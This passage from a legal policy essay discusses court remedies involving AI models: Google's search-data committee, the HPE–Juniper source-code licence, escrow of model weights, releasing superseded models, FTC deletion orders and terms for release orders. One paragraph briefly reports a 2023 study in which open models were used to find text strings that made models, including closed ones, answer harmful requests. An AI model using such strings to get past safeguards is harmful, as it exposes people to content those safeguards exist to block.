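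Setting up the committee was slow. Mehta signed the judgment on 5 December 2025 and appointed the first three members in January, but they couldn't begin until 30 March because the parties were still negotiating their contracts. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives. Google reportedly suggested part-time roles (Tech Policy Press, *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work*). Courthouse News later reported the appointment of the last two members, an economist and a technology executive.

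The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes another delay. In early April the committee asked to interview someone at Google who knew about data security, and a month later Google still hadn't named anyone. The department expected competitors to get access in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest", about a year after the judgment. Mehta had allowed a year for this. Several new AI models can overtake the one in a lawsuit in that time.

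The parties also disagreed about how much of its rivals' information Google could see after they gave it to the committee. Google wanted everything the committee had considered. In an *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta limited Google to important material the committee had relied on, because rivals might otherwise tell the committee less. Google can see a rival's business plan only if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to assess the rival's application, and it can ask the judge to settle any dispute. A developer forced to license its model would have an even better excuse to ask for its rivals' plans, since it could say it was checking their security.

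Hiring is difficult too, because committee members and staff can't work for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave. In their August *Joint Status Report* (2026), the parties proposed a list of competitors that included Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the people best able to judge a dangerous model work for those companies or would like to. The restriction prevents obvious conflicts of interest, but it means a court will have to pay well or borrow experts from a public institute.

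European regulators have also ordered Google to share search data. Google argued unsuccessfully for a filter that would have removed more than 90% of the unique searches (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Rivals in Europe, including AI chatbots, will get five years' access at prices based on cost. They must pass external audits from January 2027, but *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody outside Google will audit its own figures for costs and filtering. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, is right to complain about this. A company that dislikes an order can defeat it by overcharging or by removing the useful data, so the auditors need to check the supplier too. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, urged the European Commission to monitor closely how the privacy measures work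 in practice.

### The stay and the appeal

In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the data and search-results orders until its appeal was over. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Google feared harm to advertisers and users' privacy. Mehta refused on 7 May. Nobody yet knew the licence terms, the safeguards or the recipients, so he thought Google couldn't show irreparable harm. *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google can ask again once a competitor is lined up for access.

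This let the committee keep preparing while Google handed nothing over. It would be a good example to follow in an AI case, but only if the developer gets a ruling on the stay before anyone receives the weights.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court in Washington to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has told Mehta that the enforcers' latest proposals go beyond his order. The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search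 services to rivals* (2026) that the company has also asked a court in Luxembourg to suspend the similar EU order.

### Licensing Juniper's source code

The settlement between the Justice Department and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) comes closer to licensing an AI product itself. HPE wanted to buy Juniper Networks for about $14 billion. Both companies sold equipment that runs office wireless networks, and the department sued in January 2025 because the merged company and Cisco would together have had more than 70% of the American market.

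Juniper's main attraction was Mist, software that uses AI to find and fix network faults. Under the June 2025 settlement, HPE could buy Juniper if it sold one of its own wireless businesses and auctioned a licence to the source code for Mist's AI operations software. The licence is perpetual and non-exclusive, so HPE can keep using the code. The buyer can also get technical help and hire some of the staff who know the product.

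That last term supplies the know-how that American chemical firms lacked when they licensed German patents. A licensee of model weights would need the same kind of help to become a new developer rather than another user.

The Mist code helps run office networks, so a leak would mainly hurt HPE's business. An auction is a poor way to choose who gets a dangerous model, however, because the highest bidder may have weak security. Bidders should have to pass security tests before they can make an offer.

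A federal judge had to approve the settlement under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that requires courts to check whether such deals are in the public interest. Judge Casey Pitts let a group of states join the case to question how the settlement came about. Roger Alford, who lost his senior post in the department's antitrust division soon after the deal, publicly blamed lobbyists for the settlement.

The Tunney Act test is easy to meet. In an earlier case about Microsoft, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1995 that a judge should not reject a settlement just because another remedy would be better. The approval of the HPE settlement is therefore useful evidence that a court will accept a source-code licence, but it does little to show that the licence will restore competition. HPE also agreed to the settlement so that it could complete a merger, whereas a developer that has lost at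 trial gets nothing in return for cooperating.

### Escrow and delayed release

In escrow, a neutral agent holds something valuable until agreed conditions are met. Software customers have long used escrow to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A court could use it when a charity has broken a promise to publish a model that is still too dangerous to release.

The developer would give the agent an encrypted copy of the weights, along with the code and instructions needed to run them. The agent would run the model on an isolated machine and confirm that it gives the same test results as the model in the lawsuit. A checksum would later show whether anyone had altered the file. The court could then split the decryption key between the agent, a public institute and its own adviser, so that opening the file would require any two of the three.

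Escrow stops the developer from deleting or weakening the model during an appeal, and it protects the claimant if the developer goes bankrupt. It also creates another copy for thieves to steal. Splitting the decryption key makes the encrypted file much less useful to them, but the escrow agent needs good security whenever it runs the model.

Old software escrows often failed because nobody had checked whether the deposit was complete. A missing file would be harder to replace after the developer's staff had left, so the escrow agent should test the deposit in the first few weeks.

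The release date is harder to choose. Open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months in 2026, so an open model will often have matched one that has spent a year in escrow. Publishing the escrowed model would then do little harm, but it would also bring the public little benefit. The judge could instead issue a continuing order that requires the charity to publish each of its models once independent tests show that open models have matched it in every dangerous subject. Donors would regularly get useful models, though a little late, and no release would give attackers much they couldn't already download.

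A continuous order would need years of supervision, and the developer might train each model with publication in mind or stop making models the order covers. Such an order is probably too much to impose for one past wrong on a company that never promised openness.

### An older model instead

A court can give the public something immediately by ordering a company to release a model it has already replaced. Some developers release such models voluntarily. In August 2025, Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, about a month after it introduced Grok 4.

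This remedy works better for a broken promise to publish than for a monopoly, because a rival needs a recent model to compete with the company's current product.

Releasing an older model is still permanent, so the court needs the same tests it would order for a new one. It should also ask how closely the old and new models are related. Developers sometimes make a new product by training an older model further, and publishing the older one would give away much of the newer one. The old weights can also help people attack the new model's safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

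### Deleting the model

Model deletion, the opposite remedy, requires the developer to destroy the model, usually because it trained the model on data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy since 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms made from that data. The consultancy was already bankrupt, so the order had little effect on it.

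The photo-storage company Everalbum used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, which it also sold to other businesses. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to delete the models it had developed with those pictures. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the models made from them.

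Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, argued in 2021 that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. Deleting only the data would leave the company with the algorithm, which is most of what it wanted.

Critics think deleting a whole model can be badly out of proportion, since it destroys the lawful work too, even if only one photograph in a million was unlawful. Tiffany Li, a law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that deletion could hurt small start-ups most. A large company can afford to train a replacement, perhaps within months, while a small one may close. Deletion also gives nothing to the people whose data the company took, and the FTC can't easily check that no copy survives.

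Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica never answered the FTC's complaint, so these cases don't establish that the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested it. The models were also small, specialised products. Destroying a leading language model would cost its developer far more and would hurt millions of customers who had done nothing wrong.

Deletion has a major safety advantage over publication because a mistake can be fixed by training the model again, though this is expensive. A court that orders deletion should still keep an encrypted copy until the appeals are over. Deletion is useless once a developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can delete only its own copy.

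### Drafting the order

If a judge decides that a model should become public, either now or after some time in escrow, the order needs five provisions. Leaving out any of them could do serious damage.

**Tests before release.** The order should identify the exact version of the model by its checksum, name the subjects the testers must cover, and require fresh results shortly before publication. Otherwise the company might test a harmless version and later add better hacking skills, which an order to publish "the model" would also release. It should also require a new comparison with open models.

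The judge should **name a technical adviser** in the order and settle the adviser's fee, budget for testers and right to examine the weights. Google's committee started work almost four months after the judgment, partly because these terms were still being negotiated. If the order fixed a publication date, a delay like that would use up the time for testing. The judge must still make the final decision. In 1998 an appeals court removed a special master, an outside expert appointed to help the judge, from an earlier Microsoft case because the judge had handed over the central questions.

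**A stay during appeal.** Under Rule 62 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction normally remains in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it. If the order doesn't address appeals and the developer's request for a stay fails or comes too late, the developer has to publish the model, which makes its appeal pointless. The order should therefore forbid publication until the appeals are over, while testing and defensive work continue. Because appeals can take years, the claimant should get access through the developer's service or a licence in the meantime. This also gives the developer less reason to prolong the case.

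**Conditions that trigger or stop release.** The order should tie release to a condition the adviser can check, such as proof that open models have matched this one, or that hospitals have installed a particular protection. Without such a condition, a temporary delay can become permanent. The order should also allow publication to be halted. If a tester finds on the evening before publication that the model can break into hospital networks, the developer needs permission to wait. Otherwise it will have to choose between contempt of court and a release that nobody can undo. The adviser should have the power to halt publication the same day. The judge should then hold a hearing within a couple of weeks, even if nobody complains, so that the developer can't easily use the halt to avoid release.

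The order should require the developer to tell the adviser at once about any theft of the weights, any newly discovered dangerous ability and any breach by a licensee, and to report every few months on the safeguards and the work that defenders have promised to do. Without these reports, the judge might release the model on a date that made sense two years earlier, unaware that the defenders had run out of money. Reporting has to continue after publication, when the developer will no longer be able to see who uses the model. The order should therefore provide money for the adviser to collect evidence from hosting sites, security teams and public institutes, so that the next judge who considers a release is better informed.
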